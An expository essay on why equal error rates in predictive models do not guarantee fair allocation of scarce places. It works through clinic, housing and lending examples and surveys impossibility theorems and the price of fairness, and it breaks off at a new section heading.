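# Why equal error rates in prediction do not guarantee fair access to scarce resources

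## From a prediction to a place in the schedule, and what "fair" can mean at each step

Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who receives something scarce, such as an appointment, a loan or a place on a training course. Researchers in algorithmic fairness commonly test whether a model makes mistakes at the same rate for every group. A model can pass this test and still be used to produce a schedule in which one group gets fewer places, waits longer or ends up worse off, because the schedule also depends on how many places exist, the rule for handing them out and the order in which people ask.

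Suppose a clinic loses time to missed appointments, so its staff train a model on past bookings to predict which patients will not turn up. The scheduler then puts two patients with a high predicted risk into the same slot, expecting at least one to stay away. If both come, one has to wait.

### From data to outcome

The clinic has records of earlier bookings, with details such as the patient's age, distance to the clinic and number of previously missed visits, and whether the patient came. The model uses these records to compute a *score* for each new booking, such as a 30% chance of a missed visit. The clinic picks a *threshold*, and the system flags any booking that scores above it. A model that sorts cases into classes in this way ("will miss the appointment" or "will attend") is called a *classifier*.

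The *allocation rule* turns predictions into decisions about who gets the resource and when. This clinic's rule is that flagged patients share slots. A person's *burden* is what the schedule imposes on them, such as a wait, a refusal or a worse slot. Where an agency uses a model to pick cases for inspection, the burden may be an investigation. The outcome comes later. One patient waits and gets treatment, while another has to collect a child from school and leaves without seeing a doctor.

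Equality between groups can mean something different at each step. *Prediction fairness* is equality in the model's errors, *allocation fairness* is equality in who receives the service or carries the burden, and *outcome fairness* is equality in how people fare afterwards.

The same prediction can lead to different treatment, depending on how the clinic uses it. If the clinic offered its flagged patients a free taxi and stopped double-booking them, the model would make the same mistakes, but a reliable patient flagged by mistake would get a ride instead of a crowded slot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives a harsher example. If a risk tool wrongly flags Black prisoners more often than white ones, that seems unfair to the Black prisoners when a flag means more time in prison, but not when it means access to helpful services.

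### Counting the mistakes

Two hundred invented patients are enough to define the usual measures.

| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss, flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Will miss, not flagged | 10 | 5 |
| Will attend, flagged | 12 | 16 |
| Will attend, not flagged | 48 | 64 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the predicted property. Here, 40% of group A and 20% of group B will miss the appointment. The *true positive rate* is the share of true cases that the model flags, which is 30 of 40 in group A and 15 of 20 in group B, or 75% in both. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-cases that the model flags, which is 12 of 60 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B, or 20% in both. A model meets *equalised odds* when its true and false positive rates are each the same across groups, as they are here. *Equal opportunity* is weaker and requires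 only that the true positive rate be the same.

Which error rate matters more depends on whether being flagged is good or bad for the person. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, point out that false positives have the strongest complaint when an institution hands out something bad, because they get it by mistake, while false negatives do when it hands out something good, because they deserved it and went without. A flag at the double-booking clinic is a burden, so equal opportunity on its own would not protect reliable patients.

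*Demographic parity* requires the system to flag, or serve, every group at the same rate. The clinic fails it, with 42% of group A flagged and 31% of group B. It also fails *calibration*, which requires a score to match the actual rate of missed appointments in every group. For example, about 30% of the patients with a score of 30% should miss their appointment in each group. A bare flag is a very coarse score, and any single percentage the clinic attached to it would be wrong for at least one group, because 30 of the 42 flagged patients in group A will miss their appointment (71%), compared with 15 of 31 in group B (48%).

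Waiting times depend on the allocation rule as well as on these figures, and a small change to the rule can change who waits. Suppose the scheduler pairs flagged patients at random from the whole list. A flagged patient who turns up then shares the slot with one of 72 others, of whom 27 also turn up, so the chance of a clash is 38% in either group. Now suppose the two groups attend on different days, so that each patient shares with someone from the same group. The chance of a clash rises to 15 in 30, or 50%, in group B and falls to 11 in 41, or 27%, in group A. The model still meets equalised odds, and reliable patients in both groups still have a 20% risk of being flagged, but flagged patients who turn up are now almost twice as likely to clash with another patient if they are in group B.

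### Why calibration and equalised odds collide

The clinic's model could not have met both equalised odds and calibration without predicting perfectly. This conflict drew public attention in 2016, in an argument over COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts across the United States use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) recounts the reply from the tool's defenders that, among defendants with the same score, roughly the same percentage went on to reoffend, whatever their race. Both sides had their numbers right, but ProPublica was comparing false positive rates and the defenders were looking at calibration.

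In the same year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no risk score can satisfy both demands unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A score can approximately satisfy both only if the data come close to one of those two cases. Morgenstern and Roth give the matching theorem for yes-or-no predictions.

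Among the invented patients, a flagged patient in group A is more likely to miss a visit than a flagged patient in group B because missed visits are more common in group A. Before flags are considered, the odds of a missed visit are 40 to 60 in group A and 20 to 80 in group B. A flag is 3.75 times as likely for a patient who will miss (75%) as for one who will attend (20%). Equalised odds makes that ratio the same in both groups, so a flag is equally strong evidence in each. Multiplying the starting odds by 3.75 gives 2.5 to 1 in group A, which is the 71% above, and a little under 1 to 1 in group B, which is the 48%.

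The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed replacing calibration with a weaker condition, "base rate tracking", which requires the difference between groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that this condition also conflicts with equalised odds in all but trivial cases.

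Since someone has to choose between equal error rates and calibration, Morgenstern and Roth suggest basing the choice on how the classifier is used. If the classifier itself makes the decision, its errors harm people, and it makes sense to spread them evenly. If it only informs a later decision, the person deciding needs predictions that mean the same thing for everyone, which is a reason to prefer calibration. In scheduling, the classifier effectively makes the decision when its flag automatically triggers double-booking, but it only informs the decision when a scheduler weighs the score against medical urgency and the state of the calendar.

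### Allocation over time

Much of the theory assumes that everyone applies at once. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler et al., 2022) describes an institution with a fixed stock of some good and a fixed list of candidates. The institution ranks the candidates and serves them from the top, as when a bank with ten loans to give lends to the ten highest-ranked of a hundred applicants.

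A clinic has to book appointments before it knows everyone who will need one. Allocation is *dynamic* when cases arrive over time, *capacity* (the number of people the institution can serve in a given period) is fixed, and each decision changes what is left for the next person. A patient who phones on Monday takes Thursday's last appointment. An equally ill patient who phones on Tuesday, perhaps because they had to work on Monday, has to wait until the following week, even if the clinic's predictive model is perfect.

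How long a mistake makes patients wait also depends on how full the clinic is. Waits grow steeply as *utilisation*, the share of capacity that demand takes up, nears 100%, because a full calendar has no gaps in which to catch up after a delay. A clash in a half-empty clinic may delay a patient by ten minutes, while in a packed one the delay continues through the afternoon. If one group mostly uses the packed clinic, equal false positive rates will produce unequal waits.

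Fixed capacity also means that the clinic does not fully control the threshold. If staff have time to telephone only the twenty riskiest patients each day, the cut-off is the twentieth patient's score, which changes daily with the mix of people on the list. A model that met equalised odds at the threshold its developers tested may not meet it at the cut-off on a given day.

*Feedback* occurs when decisions change people or data, and therefore later predictions. A patient who waited two hours in a shared slot may skip the next visit, and the missed visit will then raise that patient's predicted risk. A related difficulty is *selective labels*, where the institution records the true outcome only for cases that received a particular decision. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it never learns which of its refusals were mistakes.

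### Where to judge fairness

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which steps in this process can be fair or unfair. Some hold that equal error rates are themselves a requirement of fairness. This view is most persuasive from the point of view of a reliable patient. If she is going to keep her appointment, her group should not affect her chance of being wrongly flagged. The philosopher Grant, who defends equalised odds, also explains why that chance so often differs between groups. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good results, so a borrower from a poor neighbourhood who would repay has trouble showing it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts in its summary.

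The best-known reply is Hedden's thought experiment. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the number is above 0.5. Suppose room A has twelve coins marked 0.75 and eight marked 0.125, while room B has ten marked 0.6 and ten marked 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B, and the false negative rate is 1 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the predictor violates all except calibration. It never used the rooms to make its predictions. It makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there are close to fair, which makes their outcomes harder to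 predict. If the predictor is fair, and it is hard to see who could complain, then none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness.

Critics answer that people are not like coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply by Viganò, Hertweck and two colleagues, who argue that a coin's label states a fact about that coin, whereas most real predictions about a person rest on how other people behaved. A patient who has never missed a visit may reasonably object to being flagged because of how her neighbours behaved. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues against calibration, the criterion that Hedden does not reject, on the grounds that nobody thinks a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring amounts to unfair bias and it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

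Hedden's coin example seems to refute the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, since one counterexample is enough. It has less force against a claim about actual groups with actual histories. Lazar and Stone (2023) defend such a claim in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable loss of accuracy for others. Hedden grants part of this, allowing that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness in the model or in the society around it.

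Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and instead judges fairness by how the decision threshold is set. Long argues that fair treatment means giving the risk and harm of a mistake the same weight whoever bears them. If an hour in the waiting room costs one group of patients a morning's pay and another group nothing, the clinic should set a higher threshold for double-booking the patients who lose pay. The error rates may then be unequal, but on this view that does not make the decisions unfair.

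Prediction and allocation can then be judged separately. Kuppler and colleagues use "fairness" for the prediction algorithm and "justice" for the allocation rule, which an institution should choose on grounds such as need, desert, equality or efficiency. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may be following a just rule, but may still treat women unfairly if its model underestimates their chance of repaying. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, constructs the opposite case. Eight students apply to a university, four of them with dyslexia. The model predicts success from school grades and sorts all eight correctly, so it meets equalised odds. The university admits two of the four students without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Anyone who thinks that a learning difficulty should not affect the chance of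 a place will find this unjust, and a better model cannot help, because the model made no mistakes. The university would have to change its admission rule, for instance by setting a different cut-off for students with dyslexia. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a similar separation between procedural fairness and distributive justice.

The main reply is that only the decision rule, not the prediction, can be fair or unfair. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that a prediction affects nobody until a decision rule attaches a consequence to it, so calling a prediction fair is misleading unless the rule is also stated. In their analysis, a calibrated score is the most useful thing a modeller can deliver, even when the decision-maker has to satisfy a fairness constraint, because the constraint changes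 only the rule. If they are right, a developer who adjusts the scores to equalise errors before handing them over does not help the scheduler. However, prediction and decision are harder to separate in a running clinic, where this month's allocation becomes next month's training data.

Consequentialists judge the whole process by its results. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) consider a public defender's office with a limited budget for driving clients to court, where a missed date can end in arrest. Using 65,193 court dates from Santa Clara County in California, and assuming that every ride secures attendance and costs $5 a mile each way, they calculated how the office would divide $50,000 a year if it spent each dollar where it would raise attendance most. It would spend $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients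 tend to live further from the courthouse. This comparison concerns equal spending; the researchers do not report whether the logistic regression behind the figures had equal error rates. Equalising the two amounts would typically buy fewer rides in total, so more people would miss court. The researchers propose asking stakeholders how many court appearances they would give up for more equal spending, then computing the policy that best fits the answer.

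Much the same argument applies to error rates. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, examine a risk score for lung cancer with a recommended screening cut-off of 2%. Among people who have the disease, doctors using that cut-off would fail to recommend screening for 44% of Hispanic people and 10% of Black people. To bring that share to about 15% in every group, they would have to screen Hispanic people from a risk of 1.1% and Black people only from 2.3%. Since 2% is meant to be the point at which the benefits of a scan equal its harms, equalising the rates would put some Hispanic people through scans likely to do them more harm than good, and would deny scans to some Black people who stood to gain.

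This example depends on having enough scanners. Coots and colleagues classify lung screening as a decision without a resource constraint, so the cut-off can be set exactly where benefit and harm balance. When places are scarce, the cut-off is higher, and people on both sides of it would benefit from a place. Moving places from one group to another then helps some people but leaves others worse off, and usually lowers the total benefit. That loss is called the *price of fairness*. Whether it is justified depends on how benefits should be distributed, which the total doesn't show. A consequentialist can reply by including the value of equality in the calculation, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do, but the result then depends heavily on whose values are used. Lazar and Stone object to giving engineers that job, and warn them against the technocratic pursuit of "just societies". In their view,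 modellers are properly responsible for the justice of the predictions.

Nobody in this dispute claims that equal error rates are enough. Grant calls equalised odds a requirement, and a system can meet one requirement and still fail on other grounds. Philosophical argument cannot settle how often, or how badly, real schedules fail in this way.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematicians can prove what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether equalised odds can still hold when the number of places is fixed, and they can use queueing formulas to calculate how long each group will wait. These results are certain only for settings that match the assumptions. Researchers can also use computer experiments to change one thing at a time, such as the order of service, and see whether a gap between groups appears or closes, but the simulated patients behave as the programmer decided they would.

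Researchers can test a new allocation rule on real records instead of invented patients, as some have done with appointment data. This shows how the rule would have scheduled the people who actually came, but not how they would have reacted to a different schedule. Researchers can observe those reactions when a system is in use, but it is hard to separate the model's effect from everything else that changed in the same months. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who comes under the new rule, is the most direct way to find out whether the rule caused a difference, at least where and when the trial took place.

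Some researchers call a model fair if it meets equalised odds, others if it is calibrated or flags every group at the same rate. A finding about a model that is fair in one sense may not hold for a model that is fair in another, so results are hard to compare without knowing which definition each model meets.

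## Proofs about a limited number of places

Two groups of 1,000 people apply to a clinic for treatment. In group A 400 people need it, and in group B 200 do. The clinic's model flags 80% of the people in need and 10% of the rest in both groups, so it meets equalised odds. It flags 380 people in group A (320 correctly, 60 mistakenly) and 240 in group B (160 correctly, 80 mistakenly). Only flagged people can get a place, and the clinic has 310 places for these 620 people, so it needs a rule for choosing among them.

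| Allocation rule | Places for A | Places for B | Share of those in need served, A | Share of those in need served, B | People in need served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among everyone flagged | 190 | 120 | 40% | 40% | 240 |
| Group with the more reliable flags first | 310 | 0 | 65% | 0% | 261 |
| Two sites with 155 places each | 155 | 155 | 33% | 52% | 234 |

The lottery halves every rate, so people in need have a 40% chance of a place and the others have a 5% chance, whichever group they belong to. The allocation therefore meets equalised odds, as the model did.

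A flag is correct 84% of the time in group A and 67% of the time in group B, because need is more common in group A. A clinic that wants its 310 places to reach as many people in need as possible will therefore give them all to group A instead of holding a lottery, and nobody in group B will get treatment.

In the last row, each group attends its own site, and each site holds its own lottery for 155 places. Neither group has priority, but 380 flagged people compete at one site and 240 at the other. Splitting the 310 places 190 to 120 would give flagged people at both sites the same chance.

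Equalised odds therefore still holds when every flagged person has the same chance of a place, but it can fail when the allocation rule depends on group membership or something correlated with it, such as where people live.

### Keeping equalised odds with a fixed number of places

The lottery among flagged people is also the best the clinic can do if the allocation has to meet equalised odds. In *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia show how to find the best such allocation in general. They assume a calibrated score for each group and a fixed number of identical places. People in need must have the same average chance of a place whichever group they belong to, and the same rule applies separately to people not in need. Within these constraints, the institution tries to give as many places as possible to people in need.

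Some allocation always satisfies equalised odds, since the institution can ignore the scores and hold a lottery among all applicants. To find a better one, Gölz and colleagues draw a graph with the chance of a place for people in need on the horizontal axis and the chance for everyone else on the vertical axis. Each group has a region of points that the institution could achieve for it, and serving people in order of their scores gives the region's lower edge. Equalised odds requires all the groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. The allocations that fill every place lie on a downward-sloping line, and the best one is the point furthest to the right on the part of the line inside the overlap. For the clinic, that point is a 40% chance for people in need and a 5% chance for everyone else, which is the result of the lottery among the flagged.

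To achieve equality, the clinic treats 240 people in need instead of 261, a loss of 8%. Gölz and colleagues calculated the loss for loans, using the FICO credit scores of 174,047 Americans in four racial groups. Under equalised odds, the number of loans going to people who would repay fell by less than 3.5%, however many loans there were.

If the clinic finds extra places, nobody's chance of getting a place should fall. Gölz and colleagues also prove that a rule can guarantee this along with equalised odds, without any further loss, although most natural ways of sharing out the places within each group would fail to do so.

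Departures cause much more trouble. Suppose the 760 people in group B whom the model did not flag withdraw their applications. They had no chance of a place, and the clinic still has 310 places, but their leaving harms the flagged applicants. The model flagged everyone left in group B, so the clinic cannot tell the 160 who need treatment from the 80 who do not, and has to give them all the same chance. Equalised odds then requires people in need and people not in need to have the same chance in group A as well, which is possible only if the clinic ignores the flags there. So all 1,240 remaining applicants enter one lottery for the 310 places. A flagged person's chance drops from 50% to 25%, and the number of people in need who get treatment drops from 240 to 140.

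*Population monotonicity* requires that nobody be worse off when someone else leaves and the number of places stays the same. Gölz and colleagues prove that a rule satisfying both this and equalised odds will, in some cases, serve only a tiny fraction of the people in need that the best equalised-odds rule would serve. In one version of their construction the number falls from ten to one, and in a larger version from a hundred to one. *Consistency* requires that if some people leave and take their places with them, everyone else's chances stay the same. Only a lottery among all applicants satisfies both consistency and equalised odds. As in the clinic example, any group might shrink to people with a single score, so a rule that meets both requirements has to ignore scores from the start.

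In the credit data, also requiring population monotonicity brought the results close to those of a lottery among all applicants, which can lose up to 30% of the good loans. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a college that has to cut one student's financial aid because another student turned aid down. They think their results strengthen the case against equalised odds as a standard.

A defender could avoid the paradox by having the clinic keep counting everyone who originally applied, so that withdrawals change nothing. But the fairness of the allocation would then depend on people who were never going to get a place. A clinic could change its false positive rate in group B just by encouraging or discouraging hopeless applications.

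*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) contains a related theorem about counterfactual equalised odds, a version of the criterion that classifies people by what would have happened to them under a particular decision. When the budget is limited, the populations in which an efficient policy can satisfy this criterion have "measure zero", which means roughly that a population picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it does not rule out an efficient policy that comes close.

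### Filling places one at a time

In *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021) consider an employer who sees applicants one by one, in random order, and hires the first one the model approves.

If the clinic filled its places this way, each place would have a 52% chance of going to someone in need from group A (320 of the 620 flagged people) and a 26% chance of going to someone in need from group B. A person in need would have the same chance of a place in either group, but people in need from group A would get twice as many places because there are twice as many of them. Khalili and colleagues consider this unfair when there are few posts. They propose *equal selection*, which requires a post to be as likely to go to a qualified member of one group as to a qualified member of the other. They prove that a classifier meeting equal opportunity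 achieves equal selection only if the two groups have equal numbers of qualified applicants.

Whether that is a fault in equal opportunity depends on what the places are for. Khalili and colleagues describe 100 qualified applicants for three places, 90 from one group and ten from the other. A lottery would give all three places to the larger group about 73% of the time, which is a problem if the places are seats on a committee that should represent both groups. Equal selection would give each group one and a half places on average. But a qualified applicant from the smaller group would then have a 15% chance of getting a place, and one from the larger group less than 2%, which is hard to defend if the places are hospital beds.

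Khalili and colleagues also prove that an employer can meet a common version of equal opportunity while rejecting everyone in one group. This can happen when the model gives scores, a higher threshold always makes a hire more likely to be qualified, and there is no deadline. The employer then does best by waiting for someone with a nearly perfect score. Hardly any qualified people have one, so the true positive rate is close to zero in both groups. If the rule allows a gap of one percentage point, the employer can accept 0.9% of qualified applicants from one group and none from the other.

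They ran the calculation with FICO scores, in a pool where 12% of applicants were Black. With a one-point tolerance, there was a 99.0% chance that the place went to a White applicant who would repay, and no chance that it went to a Black applicant who would repay. When they added a time limit, requiring at least an even chance of filling the place within 100 applicants, these probabilities became 94.7% and 4.2%. Equal selection without the time limit gave 48.3% and 49.1%, and the chance that the person selected would repay fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%.

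The result depends on allowing a small gap between the two groups' true positive rates. If the rates had to be exactly equal, one could not be zero while the other was above zero. A gap of one percentage point is small when the rates are around 80%, but when places are so scarce that the rates are below 1%, it allows one group to be excluded entirely. An auditor could avoid this problem by checking the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference.

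### Fair parts that combine unfairly

So far the clinic has used one model for one purpose, but people usually face several decisions. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that decisions can be fair separately but unfair together. They mostly use *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances.

Dwork and Ilvento's main example is an advertising slot for which a recruiter and a seller of household goods both bid. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, and the recruiter has a 50% chance of bidding for each of them. The seller, who always wins when both bid, has a 60% chance of bidding for the first person and a 20% chance of bidding for the second, because the first is more likely to buy. The first person then sees the job advertisement 20% of the time (40% of 50%) and the second 40% of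 the time. The recruiter treated them identically, and the seller had a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial standards of similarity, and any rule for choosing between the tasks when both select the same person, some pair of individually fair classifiers produces this kind of unfairness.

A simple remedy is for the advertising platform to first draw lots to decide which advertiser may use the slot, and then run only that advertiser's classifier. With even odds, each person sees the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the slot sometimes stays empty when the other advertiser would have used it.

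A recruiter who tries to fix this problem by watching group averages may make it worse for some people. Suppose the seller bids heavily for new mothers, so too few women see the job advertisement. The recruiter then bids more for women in general, reaches more women who are not mothers, and meets the target for women overall. Mothers still do not see the advertisement, and the recruiter may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

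Access can also be unequal when people apply for the same thing in several places. Suppose everyone in two groups is qualified. Each member of group B has a 75% chance of acceptance at any one college, while half of group A have a 100% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Both groups average 75%, so each college meets equal opportunity. If everyone applies to two such colleges, 12.5% of group A get no offer, twice the 6.25% in group B, because a second application doesn't help the people in group A who were certain to get in with the first.

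Dwork and Ilvento do not regard this as a serious injustice, because the second application brought everyone's chances closer together. They take the example as evidence that group averages can be misleading. Someone who cares mainly about who ends up with no college at all could reasonably disagree. The disagreement is about whether fairness concerns individuals' chances or group totals, a question the proof does not settle.

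The order in which people apply also matters. People with friends at a company hear about its vacancies first, and if the company fills its posts as suitable candidates appear, it may never consider those who apply later. When the company has the full list of applicants, it can shuffle the names and apply a fair classifier to each in turn until the posts are full, which Dwork and Ilvento prove is individually fair. But no fair method exists if the company has to fill exactly ten posts, does not know how many people will apply, and cannot rule out the worst possible order. It must accept the first ten applicants in case nobody else applies, which leaves no post for an eleventh. A clinic that takes bookings by telephone has a similar problem, but it can leave some appointments empty or hold them back for late callers.

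### What fairness costs when places are scarce

In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) prove that if extra places always reduce harm, and an institution reduces harm to the worst-off group as much as it can, harm will be equal across groups. If one group were better off, the institution could take a place from it to help the others.

Whether the loss from requiring fairness grows as places become scarcer depends partly on how one measures it. If 20% of people are in need and there are places for 1%, at most 5% of those in need can get one, so requiring fairness cannot lower that share by more than five percentage points. But the share of places that go to people in need could, in principle, fall from 100% to zero.

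Goethals and colleagues measured the second quantity on six datasets, setting a separate threshold for each group so that the allocation met either demographic parity or equal opportunity at every level of capacity from 1% to 100%. The quantity was highest at low capacity in four datasets, at medium capacity in a Dutch census dataset and at high capacity in a dataset of American law students. The capacity at which it peaked roughly follows how common the predicted property is. About 89% of the law students passed the bar exam, so a school choosing half of them could fill its places with likely passers from any group. The COMPAS data fit this pattern less well, because 52% of the defendants counted as low risk but the quantity was still highest at low capacity.

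Averaged over all levels of capacity, demographic parity lowered the share of well-used places by between 0.1 and 6.9 percentage points, and equal opportunity lowered it by at most 1.4. When the researchers added random noise to the data of the disadvantaged group, the reduction grew faster under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. This happened because equal opportunity required the institution to find people in need at the same rate in both groups, even though it could no longer recognise them in the disadvantaged group.

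They also used census data on income to test three standard methods for making a classifier fairer. The gap in selection rates varied widely as they moved the threshold away from its default. A test at the default threshold is therefore weak evidence about the gap at a clinic whose threshold depends on its capacity.

In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study how large the loss can get. They define the price of fairness as the number of people in need served by the best unrestricted allocation, divided by the number served by the best fair one. Their theorems concern models that are calibrated in every group but can identify high-risk people much better in one group than in another, perhaps because that group has fuller medical records.

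An extreme case shows the mechanism. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of them in need, and there are 100 places. In group A, the model gives a score of 100% to everyone in need and 0% to everyone else. In group B, it cannot distinguish those in need from the others, and gives everyone a score of 10%.

| Requirement | Places for A | Places for B | People in need served, A | People in need served, B | Total |
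|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity | 9 | 91 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The clinic needs one place to reach a person in need in group A and ten in group B. To serve equal numbers of people in need, it has to give group B ten places for each one it gives group A, and most of group B's places go to people who do not need treatment. The price of fairness is 5.5. If only ten people in each group were in need and there were ten places, it would be about 50, and it grows without limit as need becomes rarer. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the same can happen with *max-min fairness*, which makes the number served in the worst-off group as large as possible relative to its size. When need is equally common in both groups and places are scarce enough, the two requirements lead to the same allocation.

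*Proportional fairness* is a compromise from the theory of resource allocation. With two groups of equal size, it maximises the product of the numbers of people in need served in each group. Doubling the number served in one group therefore counts as much as doubling it in the other, even if people in need are harder to find in one of them. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that in this case the proportionally fair allocation serves at least half as many people in need as the unrestricted allocation would, apart from a small allowance for calibration errors.

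They also propose *achievable equal opportunity*, which compares the number of people in need served in each group with the number the clinic could have served if that group had received every place. The clinic could have served 100 people in need from group A or ten from group B, so serving 50 and five counts as equal because each is half the possible number. This is the same allocation as under proportional fairness. With *m* groups, the rule always serves at least 1/*m* as many people in need as could be served without a fairness rule.

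The theorems limit how much fairness reduces the number of people in need who get treated, but they do so by accepting a good deal of inequality. A person in need has a 50% chance of treatment in group A and a 5% chance in group B, and the new definition of equal opportunity counts that as fair because the clinic could not have found most of group B's patients anyway. A patient in group B may object that the clinic's ignorance is the injustice. The theorems treat the clinic's information as fixed, but the clinic could reduce both the inequality and the loss in treatment by collecting better information about group B.

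The unbounded price of fairness is a worst-case result. Goethals and colleagues found average losses of 1.4 points or less for equal opportunity, which suggests that losses on ordinary datasets can be much smaller, although most of their models ranked people about equally well in both groups.

### Places fixed before demand is known

A health service has to decide where to put its doctors before anyone falls ill. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) study this kind of problem in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*. In their model, everyone can see who needs help once the need arises, so there is no classifier and there are no mistakes about individuals. An allocation is fair if a person in need has the same chance of help in every place, which is equal opportunity applied to the allocation.

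In one example, a committee has two generators for two villages and cannot move them after a storm. Each generator can power one house. In a given week, village A has a 40% chance of a power cut that affects two houses, and village B has a 70% chance of one that affects three. Putting both generators in village B restores power to an average of 1.4 houses a week, the highest possible average, but houses in village A never get a generator. Putting one in each village lowers the average to 1.1, and a house that loses power then has a 50% chance of getting a generator in village A and a 33% chance in village B.

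Neither arrangement is exactly fair, because generators come in whole units. The committee could equalize access by putting one generator in each village in four weeks out of five and both in village B in the remaining week, chosen at random. A house without power would then have a 40% chance of getting a generator in either village. An average of 1.16 such houses would get one each week, so exact equality would reduce the benefit by about 17%.

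Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if the institution allocates whole units and does not randomise in this way, the price of fairness has no upper limit, even if the rule allows some difference between places. If the institution can divide the resource or randomise, and allows the chances to differ by up to α, the price is at most 1/α. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the price is at most 10, so the institution could still lose 90% of the benefit. If the chances must be exactly equal, the price again has no limit.

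For some common patterns of demand, the most efficient division of places is also fair. This happens when demand at one location is a scaled-up copy of demand at another, as with exponential distributions, where small demands are common and large ones increasingly rare. Suppose demand averages 100 people at one clinic and 200 at another, both follow exponential distributions, and there are 300 places. The most efficient division is 100 and 200, because an extra place is then equally likely to be used at either clinic. At each clinic, a person in need has a 63% chance of getting a place. The most efficient division is also fair for Weibull distributions with the same shape.

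The villages do not meet this condition because a power cut is more likely in one than in the other, not just larger. A planner can therefore use past demand to check whether fairness is likely to greatly reduce the overall benefit. Records that count only the people served would leave out unmet demand, a problem that belongs in the discussion of feedback.

### Why equal places rarely bring equal results

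Groups can receive places at the same rate and still fare differently afterwards. In 2018 a committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority reported that the county's system seemed to match Black and White people to housing at equal rates, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses this system as its main case and proves that equal allocation and equal outcomes are usually incompatible.

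Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would find stable housing without help. If a housing unit raises anyone's chance by 30 percentage points, and the county houses the same share of each group, the gap stays at 20 points however many units there are. The county can equalise both the share given units and the share who end up in stable housing only if group B benefits more from a unit, and the extra benefit multiplied by the share given units equals the original gap. For example, if a unit adds 10 points in group A and 50 in group B, the extra benefit is 40 points, and both groups reach 65% when the county houses half of each. With units for only 30% of each group, group A reaches 63% and group B reaches 55%.

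Jo and colleagues prove that using a score to give priority to people in greater need does not generally lead to equal results, even when the score is calibrated in every group. Los Angeles has used a vulnerability score from 0 to 17 to set such priorities.

A simpler score has two levels, low need and high need. Without help, 75% of low-need people and 25% of high-need people find stable housing in both groups. High-need people make up 30% of group A and 70% of group B, so the overall rates without help are again 60% and 40%. If a unit raises a high-need person's chance of stable housing by 40 percentage points, and the county houses every high-need person and nobody else, the rates rise to 72% and 68%. No other rule based only on the score would leave a smaller gap, because housing low-need people would mostly help group A, which has more of them, and housing fewer high-need people would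 mostly hurt group B. If a unit added 60 points instead, the county could close the gap by housing five in six high-need people, and both groups would reach 75%.

The county can do more if it takes group membership into account. With 1,000 people in each group and a benefit of 40 percentage points, it could house all 700 high-need people in group B and only 200 of the 300 in group A, which would bring both groups to 68%. Jo and colleagues prove that equal results are always possible in this way if there are enough units and if housing would improve each worse-off group's results by at least the amount it lags behind. But 100 high-need people in group A would go without units that they would have received if they had been in group B, and the law often forbids decisions based on group membership.

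The county could still narrow the gap without using group membership if it considered how much each person would benefit from a unit, as well as how badly they would do without one. The people who benefit most are not always the most vulnerable, so the county may pass over some of the people the score was meant to protect.

All these results assume that the county can change who gets a unit but not how much good a unit does. If people in group B lose their housing for reasons the county could address, it could narrow the gap without taking a unit from anyone.

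## Calculations of who waits, and how long

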